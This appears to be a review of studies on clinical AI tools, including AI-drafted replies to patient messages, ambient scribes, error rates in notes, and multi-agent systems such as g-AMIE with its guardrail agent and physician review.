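| From starting the reply to sending it | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians who kept the draft wrote faster but took longer to start, and the four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who started from a draft but discarded nearly all of it took longest to write, at 100 seconds. The rows don't add up to the totals because each figure summarises its own distribution.

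The clinicians chose when to use a draft and probably chose the better ones, which should make drafts look more useful than they are on average. Even so, the drafts saved no time. Replies based on drafts were about 60% longer (54 words compared with 34). If patients value the extra words, clinicians produced more for the same effort. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not ask patients whether they valued the longer replies, or survey clinicians about trust or workload.

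They expect clinicians to get faster with practice, but people in this study had little, since the 919 replies among 100 people over 16 weeks averaged about one per person every 12 days. The study therefore gives a fair picture of a tool's first months but is a poor guide to what happens once people use it habitually.

### Estimating the editing a draft needs

The health system behind the Dartmouth study did not let researchers use their models on live patient messages, so Seegmiller and colleagues had no editing to time. They estimated how much a clinician would need to change instead. Their data came from about 146,000 exchanges between primary care clinicians and 10,105 patients, but nearly all of these served to train models. The tests themselves were much smaller:

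- 300 real patient messages, with replies that four paid nurses wrote after being asked what they would say with unlimited time
- 300 real patient messages, with the replies that clinicians had actually sent
- 100 partly synthetic messages, which the researchers could safely show to commercial models

For each draft, the LLM judge described earlier supplied the number of matches (M), of sentences the clinician would have to add (A) and of sentences they would have to delete (D). The researchers combined the three into a score that runs from 0 to 1:

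score = 2M ÷ (2M + A + D)

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.26, with a prompt that described the eight themes of a good reply. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.25 after Seegmiller and colleagues trained it on improved and deliberately worsened replies. They conclude that either model would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%.

That percentage is easy to misread. Suppose a clinician wants to send ten sentences and the draft has twenty, of which four match. The clinician must add six sentences and delete sixteen. The score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of sentences in both texts, which is 8 ÷ 30, or about 0.27. Gemini's results were similar. Its score was close to 0.27, and its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 20% of their text matched anything in the clinician's reply.

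In this example the clinician makes 22 edits, more than twice the ten needed to write the same ten-sentence reply from blank. The 22 edits are 27% fewer than the 30 needed to delete the whole draft and then write the reply, but a clinician who picks a blank reply has no draft to delete. The draft may still save time, since deleting a sentence is quicker than composing one. The score doesn't show whether it does, because it gives additions and deletions equal weight.

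A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad draft. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the average score across 40 of the partly synthetic messages was 0.24. Experienced clinicians answer the same patient differently. One might ask a tired patient about dizziness and blood pressure, while another asks about weight loss and diet. Perhaps no general-purpose draft could score much higher, and the researchers argue that models need to learn each clinician's preferences.

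The scores were lower on real messages. The small models that the researchers could run on the hospital's secure server averaged at most 0.14 against the nurses' ideal replies and 0.15 against the replies that clinicians had sent. The researchers did not test the commercial models on real messages for privacy reasons, so the 25% to 26% figure comes only from the 100 partly synthetic messages.

#### Answers where a clinician would ask

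The clearest difference between the drafts and the clinicians' replies was that the drafts rarely asked questions. Across the three sets, 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from small models with a basic prompt. Those drafts were much more likely than the clinicians' replies to offer an assessment (89% against 34%) or a treatment plan (82% against 19%).

Dartmouth's press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux, who wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

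That draft closes a question that should have stayed open, though everything in it may be true. A reviewer checking for hallucinations could pass it, and a tired clinician might too, because it reads like a sensible answer. Extra instructions reduced this problem considerably. After the researchers trained the small models on replies improved theme by theme, 29% of the drafts asked about symptoms.

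#### What the press made of it

The researchers did not time anyone, so the study supports neither of two published claims about editing time. According to the press release, physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* presented this possibility as a finding. Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* reported that tailoring the drafts cut physicians' editing time by 26%. Patient Care Online (2026) correctly noted that actual editing time is a subject for future work.

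The claim about slower editing seems to come from Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, who said in the press release that it *may* take longer to fix a message if you have to change 75% of it. He also guessed that drafts will bring substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. Both are reasonable opinions from someone who answers these messages. The suggestion that better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day is also reasonable, but the study did not test it.

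The press release also describes the portal as already using AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the hospital did not allow the researchers' models on live messages. The researchers adapted the models to the task as a whole, but the press release attributes the gains to adapting AI to individual physicians, which the researchers name as the next step.

### Epic's drafts and two systems built in-house

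Better access to the record might improve drafts more than a better prompt would. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*. They work mostly at the Mayo Clinic, which has two systems of its own for drafting replies to radiotherapy patients. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash searches the hospital record and a radiotherapy database for relevant facts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then writes the reply in one system, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes it in the other.

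Six clinicians from the specialty rated three drafts for each of 51 real messages. One draft came from Epic's tool and one from each of the two in-house systems. The clinicians could consult the patient's record but did not know which system had written which draft.

| | Epic | In-house, GPT-4.1 | In-house, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5, higher is better) | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
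| Expected editing (1 to 4, lower is better) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The clinicians thought that about 70% of the in-house drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and narrower for correctness. Epic's drafts became less complete as the questions got harder, while the in-house drafts did not. One would expect this if Epic's tool lacked the facts it needed, but the study can't separate the effect of better information from that of a different model or prompt.

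The in-house systems had some advantages in this test. The researchers had already used 24 earlier messages to choose among models and prompts. They also left out simple administrative requests and messages that depended on attached images, earlier correspondence or live scheduling systems. Real inboxes contain many such messages. The reviewers often disagreed, especially about correctness, where their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

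Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or patient outcomes, and they point out that a draft needing no edits still needs checking. Before sending an unedited reply about radiation side effects, a clinician must confirm the dose, dates and advice against the record, which may take longer than fixing the wording. The survey also left out replies written by clinicians, so its ranking of three systems does not show how any of them compares with a clinician.

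### Do scribes save time?

Ambient scribes have better evidence, including randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another scribe, Nabla, or carry on as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Its main outcome was the time physicians spent in each note, according to the record system's logs.

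Physicians with Nabla cut that time by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX cut it by 1.7%, which is compatible with no effect. The trial compared each scribe with usual care, not with the other, and the two intervals overlap heavily, so these results don't establish that Nabla is the better product.

The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. The trial measured the effect of having a scribe available, which is what a hospital buying licences will want to know. The effect of using one during a visit may be larger. If all the time saved with Nabla came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, it would have cut their writing time in those visits by about a third. That estimate is rough because physicians may have chosen the visits with the most to write.

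A second randomised trial found a somewhat clearer time saving. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, a day. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of clinicians get the tool one after another in random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison. It appears to be the University of Wisconsin trial that UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes.

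The largest study, published in *JAMA* by Rotenstein and colleagues, followed 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe, at five US academic institutions. It compared how adopters' and non-adopters' time changed. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. That is about 3% of the working day. Adopters chose to use the scribe, so other changes in their work may explain part of the difference.

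Adopters in the same study averaged 0.49 extra visits per week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. Many clinicians hope above all to stop writing notes at home in the evening, but adopters' time in the record after hours did not change significantly, as ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) notes. Reductions in time spent in the record were greatest among those who used the scribe in more than half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*.

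Some hospitals report bigger effects. Jefferson Health's scribe users closed their charts up to 39% faster and cut after-hours work by up to 16.6%, according to Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*. These "up to" figures are the best results, so they aren't comparable with averages from a trial. Clinicians may also close charts sooner without spending less time on them.

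In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan and Heng (2026) sent trained observers into a Singapore hospital's clinics to time nine clinicians through 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. This avoided relying on record systems, which log clicks and keystrokes and may or may not count time a clinician spends thinking at the screen as work. The hospital had built the scribe itself, and Tan and Heng report that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

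With the scribe, documentation time fell by 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation. Total time per patient was similar, at 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians spent more of the consultation looking at the patient, with eye contact rising from 69.6% to 77.1%. These results would disappoint a hospital that wants shorter queues, but patients may well prefer the extra eye contact. Only nine clinicians were studied, and they already knew the tool, so the results can't show how it would work for everyone else.

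Most of this research took place in outpatient clinics, but *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters in hospital* (September 2026) covered several hospital sites and professions. The study compared documentation time, note quality and the experience of clinicians and patients before and after clinicians began using the scribe, and concluded that it reduces the burden of documentation. This kind of comparison cannot rule out other causes of the reduction, such as a quieter season or a new note template.

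There is even less evidence from emergency departments. In the Stanford study *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, attending physicians decided for each patient whether to record. Physicians may skip the scribe when a patient is unconscious, or use it only for a long, complicated history. Either habit would distort a comparison between visits with and without the scribe.

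The pooled studies show a larger effect than the best individual ones suggest. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis in which 14 studies together showed a reduction in documentation workload of 0.71 standard deviations, which researchers usually call moderate to large. But the results varied widely, and most of the studies were low quality. The UCLA trial and the five-site *JAMA* study are probably a better guide, and they suggest savings of a few minutes to perhaps twenty minutes a day.

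AI scribes can save time for the clinician writing a note but add reading time for whoever sees the patient next. A study that Wong (2026) summarises in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* linked scribes to modestly shorter documentation time and to longer notes.

### Burnout and exhaustion

In a survey of clinicians in six US health systems that introduced Abridge's scribe in 2024, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, according to JUCM. The clinicians also estimated that they spent 0.9 fewer hours a week catching up on notes after work.

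*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports a survey with no control group. Digital health leaders at each health system recruited volunteers, who answered one questionnaire before they got the scribe and another a month later. Volunteers may be unusually frustrated when they sign up for a new tool and unusually hopeful once they have it. The researchers who did the statistical analysis took no money from Abridge, which reduces the risk of financial bias but doesn't address the biases from using volunteers.

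Improvements are smaller in randomised trials. Lukac and colleagues used three questionnaires at UCLA, and the table gives the change in each group compared with physicians without a scribe.

| Questionnaire | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Z, on burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 | +2.69 |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 | −0.23 |

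Each change is between 6% and 10% of its scale. Nabla's results for task load and exhaustion narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers treat all of these as secondary findings that larger trials need to confirm.

DAX users felt better even though they saved almost no time. Garcia's pilot of draft replies had the same pattern, so the relief may come from something other than saving time. Physicians who don't have to take notes can listen properly and don't have to remember twenty minutes of conversation until the patient leaves. Another possible explanation is that everyone knew who had a scribe, and people who get something they wanted tend to give happier answers. No trial can blind physicians to whether software is writing their notes, but following them for longer than two months would at least show whether the effect lasts after the novelty wears off.

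The stepped-wedge trial also found less exhaustion and less disengagement from other people. Professional fulfilment rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Together, the trials make it fairly likely that scribes ease the strain of documentation a little, but a fall in burnout of 13 percentage points in a month is much harder to believe.

### Errors in notes from real visits

Studies of how these tools affect clinicians' time usually don't measure accuracy. Rotenstein and colleagues, for instance, did not assess the quality of the notes. In the UCLA trial, physicians rated how often they found clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale. The average ratings were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which correspond roughly to "occasionally". According to Consultant360, the tool in the stepped-wedge trial saved time without lowering note quality.

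*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes over two months in 2024. The physicians graded 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They looked for four kinds of problem and rated each one from 0 to 5 by how much harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

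| Problem | Share of drafts | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination, something nobody discussed | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information included by accident or attributed to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician rated 4 or 5. One told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, although that was not the plan, and another wrongly said a patient had diabetes. If the graded drafts were typical, about 400 of the full set of 7,545 would have contained an error this serious.

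The graded drafts may not have been typical. The physicians were volunteers, they chose which drafts to grade within the days assigned to them, and most graded fewer than the 20 requested. They worked from memory instead of a transcript, so they could easily have missed an omission if they had also forgotten the detail. Their severity ratings also depended on personal judgement. A false statement that a patient was taking methadone, an opioid, was rated only 3, although another doctor might well prescribe differently because of it.

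These drafts came from physicians' visits with real patients, which is an advantage over the simulated consultations that Fox and colleagues used. The physicians had just seen the patients, so they also knew about things that had happened in the room but that no one had said aloud. Although the two studies have different weaknesses, both suggest that serious errors are uncommon in any one note but routine for a clinic that writes hundreds a week.

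Taylor and colleagues also had editing data from the vendor for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%. The vendor's measure cannot distinguish a draft that needed no edits from one that nobody read. The pilot also did not track how many of the serious errors remained in the signed notes. Experiments with planted errors, which a later section covers, give a better idea of how many a reviewer would miss.

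### Discharge summaries

Results from scribe trials don't carry over easily to discharge summaries. The model has to condense days or weeks of records instead of one conversation, and the doctor who relies on the summary usually wasn't present for much of the care it describes. If a scribe's draft wrongly mentions aspirin, the clinic physician can remember that nobody brought it up, but a resident discharging a patient whom four colleagues treated can't check the summary from memory.

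Mehri and colleagues assessed only GPT-4o's unedited summaries, so their study can't show how good the summaries are after a doctor corrects them, or whether correcting a summary takes less time than writing one from scratch.

In 2024, Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia ran a 16-week trial of a scribe that produced discharge summaries as well as clinical notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an evaluation based partly on surveys of staff and patients. The evaluation covered outpatient clinicians, so it did not test the scribe on the hardest summaries, those for long and complicated hospital stays.

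In a convincing trial, researchers would randomise wards or doctors, blinded reviewers would check the signed summaries against the full record, and the receiving doctors would then report what they had to correct. The researchers should also count medication errors and readmissions in the following month, since doctors write discharge summaries largely to prevent them.

### Effects on patients

The UCLA trial recorded one mild adverse event while physicians used the two scribes in roughly 15,000 visits. This is somewhat reassuring, but an error in a note may cause harm months later, for example when another doctor withholds a drug because the note lists an allergy the patient never had. A two-month trial would miss that harm. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* calls for longer studies at several institutions to measure the quality, cost and experience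 of care.

In Singapore, 27 of 39 patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more when using an AI scribe, and none felt uncomfortable with it. Tan and Heng surveyed patients only after consultations with the scribe, so it is unknown how patients of the same doctors would have answered without it.

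## Multi-agent systems built to assist clinicians

In a multi-agent system, several model instances share a task or check each other's output. These checks are meant to work like a colleague reading a letter that a doctor is unsure about. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* describes the agents as providing a "second set of eyes". Most of the evidence for these systems comes from test questions and actors playing patients, and very little comes from real patients.

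### What makes a system multi-agent

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide, check or debate a task before the system produces one output. Hwang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *DMIS Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, define an agent with a short formula:

A_role(M, I) = O

Here M is the model, I is the input for that role (including its prompt), and O is the output the role requires. Under this formula, one model can fill several roles.

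Suppose software calls one model three times after the dizzy patient's visit. The first call turns the transcript into a note. The second compares the note with the transcript and lists unsupported statements. The third rewrites the note using that list. Each call has its own role, instructions and inputs, so this is a multi-agent system. If the software instead sent the same prompt and transcript three times and kept one of the notes, it would be sampling a single agent.

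A conversation whose instructions change is harder to classify. If the model keeps the same job and history, it seems more sensible to count it as one agent working in phases.

The definition is broad. It includes the Mayo Clinic's in-house drafting systems, in which one model searches the record and another writes the reply. The label therefore says little about how much checking takes place, and agents that share a model may share its blind spots. The arrangement of the agents is more informative. Many systems combine two or more of these designs:

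| Design | How it works | Example for the dizzy patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Each agent works on the previous agent's output | One agent lists the facts and another turns them into a note |
| Monitor beside a drafter | An agent checks the drafter's text and can block or change it | The monitor removes "ECG done today" |
| Panel | Agents judge the same material separately, and a vote or another agent combines their verdicts | Cardiology and pharmacy agents each mark what the note must include |
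| Debate | Agents read each other's answers and revise their own | The two agents argue about whether the tablet caused the dizziness |
| Layered hierarchy | A manager agent directs specialist agents | The manager sends the drug list to a medication agent before a drafter starts |

Panel members can't copy answers they haven't seen, but debaters can, which affects how much their agreement is worth.

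*Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* describes a hierarchy of agents that reviews order sets, the standard bundles of tests and treatments that hospitals prepare for common conditions. A manager agent chooses which of five specialist agents goes next, then passes that agent's output to all the others. One specialist checks medications and another criticises the content. Because every agent sees the earlier output, the design also partly resembles a debate.

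### Answering patients' questions from the record

ArchEHR-QA is a competition in which research teams build systems to answer patients' questions from their hospital notes. Each case in the 2025 round contained a patient's question, a clinician's rewording of it and excerpts from the notes. The answer had to cite the note sentences that supported it. In that round, 29 teams submitted 75 systems, according to *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) reports that the data had 20 development cases and 100 test cases.

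Hwang and colleagues' entry, which came first, had six stages:

1. A context agent running OpenAI's o3 wrote medical background for the question. One patient asked whether medication alone could clear sludge from the bile duct. The agent explained that the drug may dissolve microscopic sludge in the gallbladder but not sludge blocking the duct.
2. A general medical agent labelled each note sentence as essential or not relevant and gave a reason.
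3. A recruiting agent chose specialties for an expert panel, such as cardiology or gastroenterology.
4. An agent for each specialty labelled all the sentences.
5. A decision agent weighed the labels and wrote an answer that cited its chosen sentences.
6. The system joined the patient's account, the clinician's question and the cited sentences into the final submission.

Every agent after the first ran on GPT-4.1. The system runs its stages in sequence, with a panel in the middle, and the last stage only assembles existing text.

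The entry scored 53.7 out of 100 overall, the average of 58.6 for "factuality" and 48.8 for "relevance". Despite its name, the factuality score measures only whether the system cited the right sentences:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Of the sentences the system cited, 57.9% belonged in the answer (precision). It cited 59.3% of the sentences it needed to cite (recall).

Two lower-ranked teams were slightly better at choosing sentences, with factuality scores of 59.3 and 60.4. Hwang and colleagues won because of their relevance score, which measures similarity to a reference text. The organisers had built that text from the patient's account, the clinician's question and the essential note sentences, and the winning submission had the same three parts. When the researchers submitted a summary of the chosen sentences instead, relevance on the development cases fell from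 52.9 to 31.7. Patients would surely still prefer the summary to a response that repeats their question and then quotes their chart.

The 2026 round reduces this problem. It has 167 cases and scores the choice of evidence separately from the written answer, which is limited to 75 words, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026).

The 20 development cases also give a rough idea of what the extra agents contributed. Factuality was 59.6 with the context agent but no specialists, 58.1 with specialists but no context agent, and 62.0 with both. Adding the specialists raised the score by 2.4 points, which could easily be noise with so few cases. In another version, which sorted sentences into three categories, the combination scored slightly lower than specialists alone (57.6 against 57.8). Hwang and colleagues warn that the system's running time and cost could be a problem for a busy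 patient portal.

### How g-AMIE divides the work

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2025 version called g-AMIE, for "guardrailed AMIE". It takes the patient's history, writes a SOAP note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The patient gets no diagnosis or treatment advice until a physician has approved it.

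By proposing a diagnosis, g-AMIE advises as well as drafts. It uses three agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

#### The interview

The dialogue agent works in three phases. Before each reply, it receives the conversation so far, instructions for the current phase and an updated summary of what the patient has said.

1. **Intake.** The agent asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medication and family history. It moves on when it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
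2. **Testing the diagnoses.** The agent updates its list at every turn and asks questions that help to separate the candidates. For the dizzy patient, it might ask whether the dizziness comes on when standing up or when turning over in bed.
3. **Conclusion.** The agent summarises the history, asks the patient to correct it, invites questions and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

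These phases belong to one agent because they are all part of the same interview. Asking the patient to confirm the summary is a sensible addition, since the patient may be the only person who can spot a factual error at that point.

#### The guardrail

Before each reply reaches the patient, the guardrail agent checks it for individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to avoid delaying the chat.

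The dialogue agent is instructed not to give advice, but patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give them. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

To test the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. They agreed 80% of the time, and the researchers used the labels from the two students who agreed most as the answer key. Gemini matched that key in about 96% of cases. This figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had also used the labelled conversations to tune the prompt. A guardrail can also have high accuracy while missing advice if advice is rare. For example, if only 4% of turns contained advice, a guardrail that never flagged anything would be 96% accurate.

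#### The note and the physician's screen

The third agent first writes the note's Subjective and Objective sections, which summarise the transcript. It then uses the transcript and those sections to write the Assessment and Plan. Finally, it writes a plain-language message to the patient, based on the transcript and the whole note. The software requires the note to use fixed headings, with "N/A" where the transcript contains nothing relevant.

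This order resembles the way doctors reason, but an early omission can distort what follows. In one case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of such pain as evidence against gallbladder inflammation.

The physician works in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. The main complaint appears at the top, the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the patient message on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Having the transcript beside the note is an advantage over scribes that delete their recordings.

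### The simulated examination

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE using a medical school format in which actors play patients from prepared scripts. For each of 60 scenarios, g-AMIE, a primary care physician, and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant took the history in separate text chats. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. They wrote their own notes and patient messages.

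The physician group had 20 members with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The other group had ten nurse practitioners, with a median of eight years, and ten physician assistants, with a median of six. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years, reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interview. Nineteen more then rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
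|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable overall rating after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A Gemini model graded the leading diagnoses against the scripts, but the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses. They rated its unedited notes higher for readability, completeness and accuracy, and the actors preferred talking to it. Raters judged the reviewing physician's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, but this was more than the 40.0% and 28.3% in the clinician groups.

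#### What the notes left out

All three groups did worse on completeness than on accuracy. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed in the scripts, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the clinician groups. A good doctor wouldn't be expected to ask about every symptom listed, so not every unasked symptom counts as an omission.

g-AMIE often left the Objective section empty even when the patient had reported a temperature, pulse or blood pressure, and both clinician groups did better there. The study's instructions told clinicians to put such home readings under Objective, though some reviewers would call them misplaced there.

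The plans had larger gaps. By automatic grading, g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the next steps in the scripts, only slightly more than the 32.9% and 34.1% covered by the two clinician groups. Raters often found that tests and treatments were missing. All three groups sometimes failed to send patients for urgent care when they needed it.

#### Length, time and edits

g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians. The researchers found no statistically significant link between length and ratings, but they could not rule out that longer notes seemed more complete. Physicians interviewed afterwards complained that the Subjective section often arrived as one large paragraph. They described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once.

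Reviewing a g-AMIE case took slightly longer than reviewing a clinician's case, but about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. That saving is plausible because the physician no longer conducts the interview, though the figure comes from comparing two studies. The saving over an ordinary visit is unknown, since most doctors don't consult by typing.

Across the groups, reviewing physicians thought about 40% of the sections needed a clinically significant edit. They often added tests or advice to seek urgent care, and when reviewing g-AMIE's output they also cut text. The researchers' qualitative review found that the physicians consistently corrected invented details.

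But the edits did not reliably improve the diagnoses. In g-AMIE's cases, independent raters thought editing improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Editing improved more of the clinicians' cases (10 and 12), perhaps because those diagnoses were worse to begin with. Raters also judged that the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The raters and the reviewing physicians may have disagreed about good care or had different clinical settings in mind. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that physician review will improve a good draft.

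#### Unfamiliar rules for the clinicians

The comparison with clinicians is less impressive than the table suggests. Medical schools teach doctors to form a diagnosis while they take the history, and primary care physicians are used to telling patients what they think. In this study they had to consult by text and keep their opinions from the patient, with no training in the new procedure. One physician promised a patient blood tests before the reviewer had approved them, which broke the study's rules but would be normal in most primary care practices.

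Vedadi and colleagues call the arrangement an "AI-centric workflow" and warn against treating the results as a measure of clinicians' ability in practice. g-AMIE had instructions written for this task, while the clinicians had to improvise. The reviewing physicians were also untrained in the procedure, so their edits might improve with experience.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. It shows that physicians can use the multi-agent system with actors playing patients with scripted illnesses. None of the three arms used a single-agent version of AMIE, so the study can't show whether dividing the work among agents improved anything.

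### AMIE in a primary care clinic

In the next test, 100 real patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center clinic in Boston. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues reported on the test in March 2026 in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

A physician watched each patient's chat with AMIE live through screen sharing. The physician had to stop the chat if someone seemed at risk of harm, if the chat made the patient very distressed, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The treating doctor, always a different person, received the transcript and an automatic summary with possible diagnoses.

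#### One agent or several?

Google Research calls AMIE "a research multi-agent system" when it mentions the Boston tests, but the study describes a single agent that goes through five phases: intake, history taking, testing the diagnoses, delivering an assessment and wrapping up. Each phase has its own prompt, but the agent keeps a single record of the patient that it updates throughout. AMIE then writes the summary and a management plan. If these steps count as separate roles, the system is a simple sequence under the broad definition of a multi-agent system. The study describes no guardrail agent, panel or debate.

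g-AMIE's guardrail exists to prevent it from telling patients about possible diagnoses. The AMIE system used in the clinic did tell patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, and a live physician provided the safety check. The clinic study therefore gives no evidence about whether g-AMIE's guardrail works with real patients.

#### Safety and usefulness

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. They stepped in with a comment three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean many stops in a busy clinic. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and patients knew someone was watching.

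Treating doctors returned 60 surveys, covering about 60% of the visits. In 16 surveys, they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they found it helpful in 75% and somewhat harmful in one survey, and they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, doctors compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said that visits shifted from gathering information to verifying it.

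For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the doctors could examine the patient and read the patient's record, in addition to reading AMIE's transcript.

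Patients mostly rated the chats well, but fewer than half felt that AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Raters graded the conversations, diagnoses and plans, but the study gives no error or omission rate for the summaries, which is the most important missing number for a clinician who plans to rely on them.

The set-up also took a lot of physician time, since a doctor had to watch each chat before another doctor saw the patient. Halfway through, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow, so the results come from both models.

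### Discharge summaries written in steps

Stanford has tested a system that is closer to everyday paperwork. MedAgentBrief, which Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe, drafts hospital-course summaries in three steps:

1. It writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note.
2. It adds information from the remaining progress notes in date order and tags each new statement with its source.
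3. It checks the summary for unsupported claims and turns the tags into citations.

The researchers call this a multi-step workflow. The workflow also passes the three-call test as a sequence with a monitor at the end, even when one model performs every step, because the steps have different tasks, prompts and inputs.

The test compared the workflow with a single prompt on the records of 30 past patients. Senior physicians had picked three facts per patient that a good summary must include, and a jury of ten language models voted on whether each fact was there. With GPT-4o, the workflow raised the share of key facts included from 48% to 65%, which still leaves out about one in three. It helped every model tested, but cost more and took longer. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the final check and how much from going through the notes one at a time.

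In August 2025, Stanford began using the system in a 24-bed hospital unit, this time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the unit's 11 physicians received drafts by email every morning for ten weeks and were free to ignore them. They used text from the drafts in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

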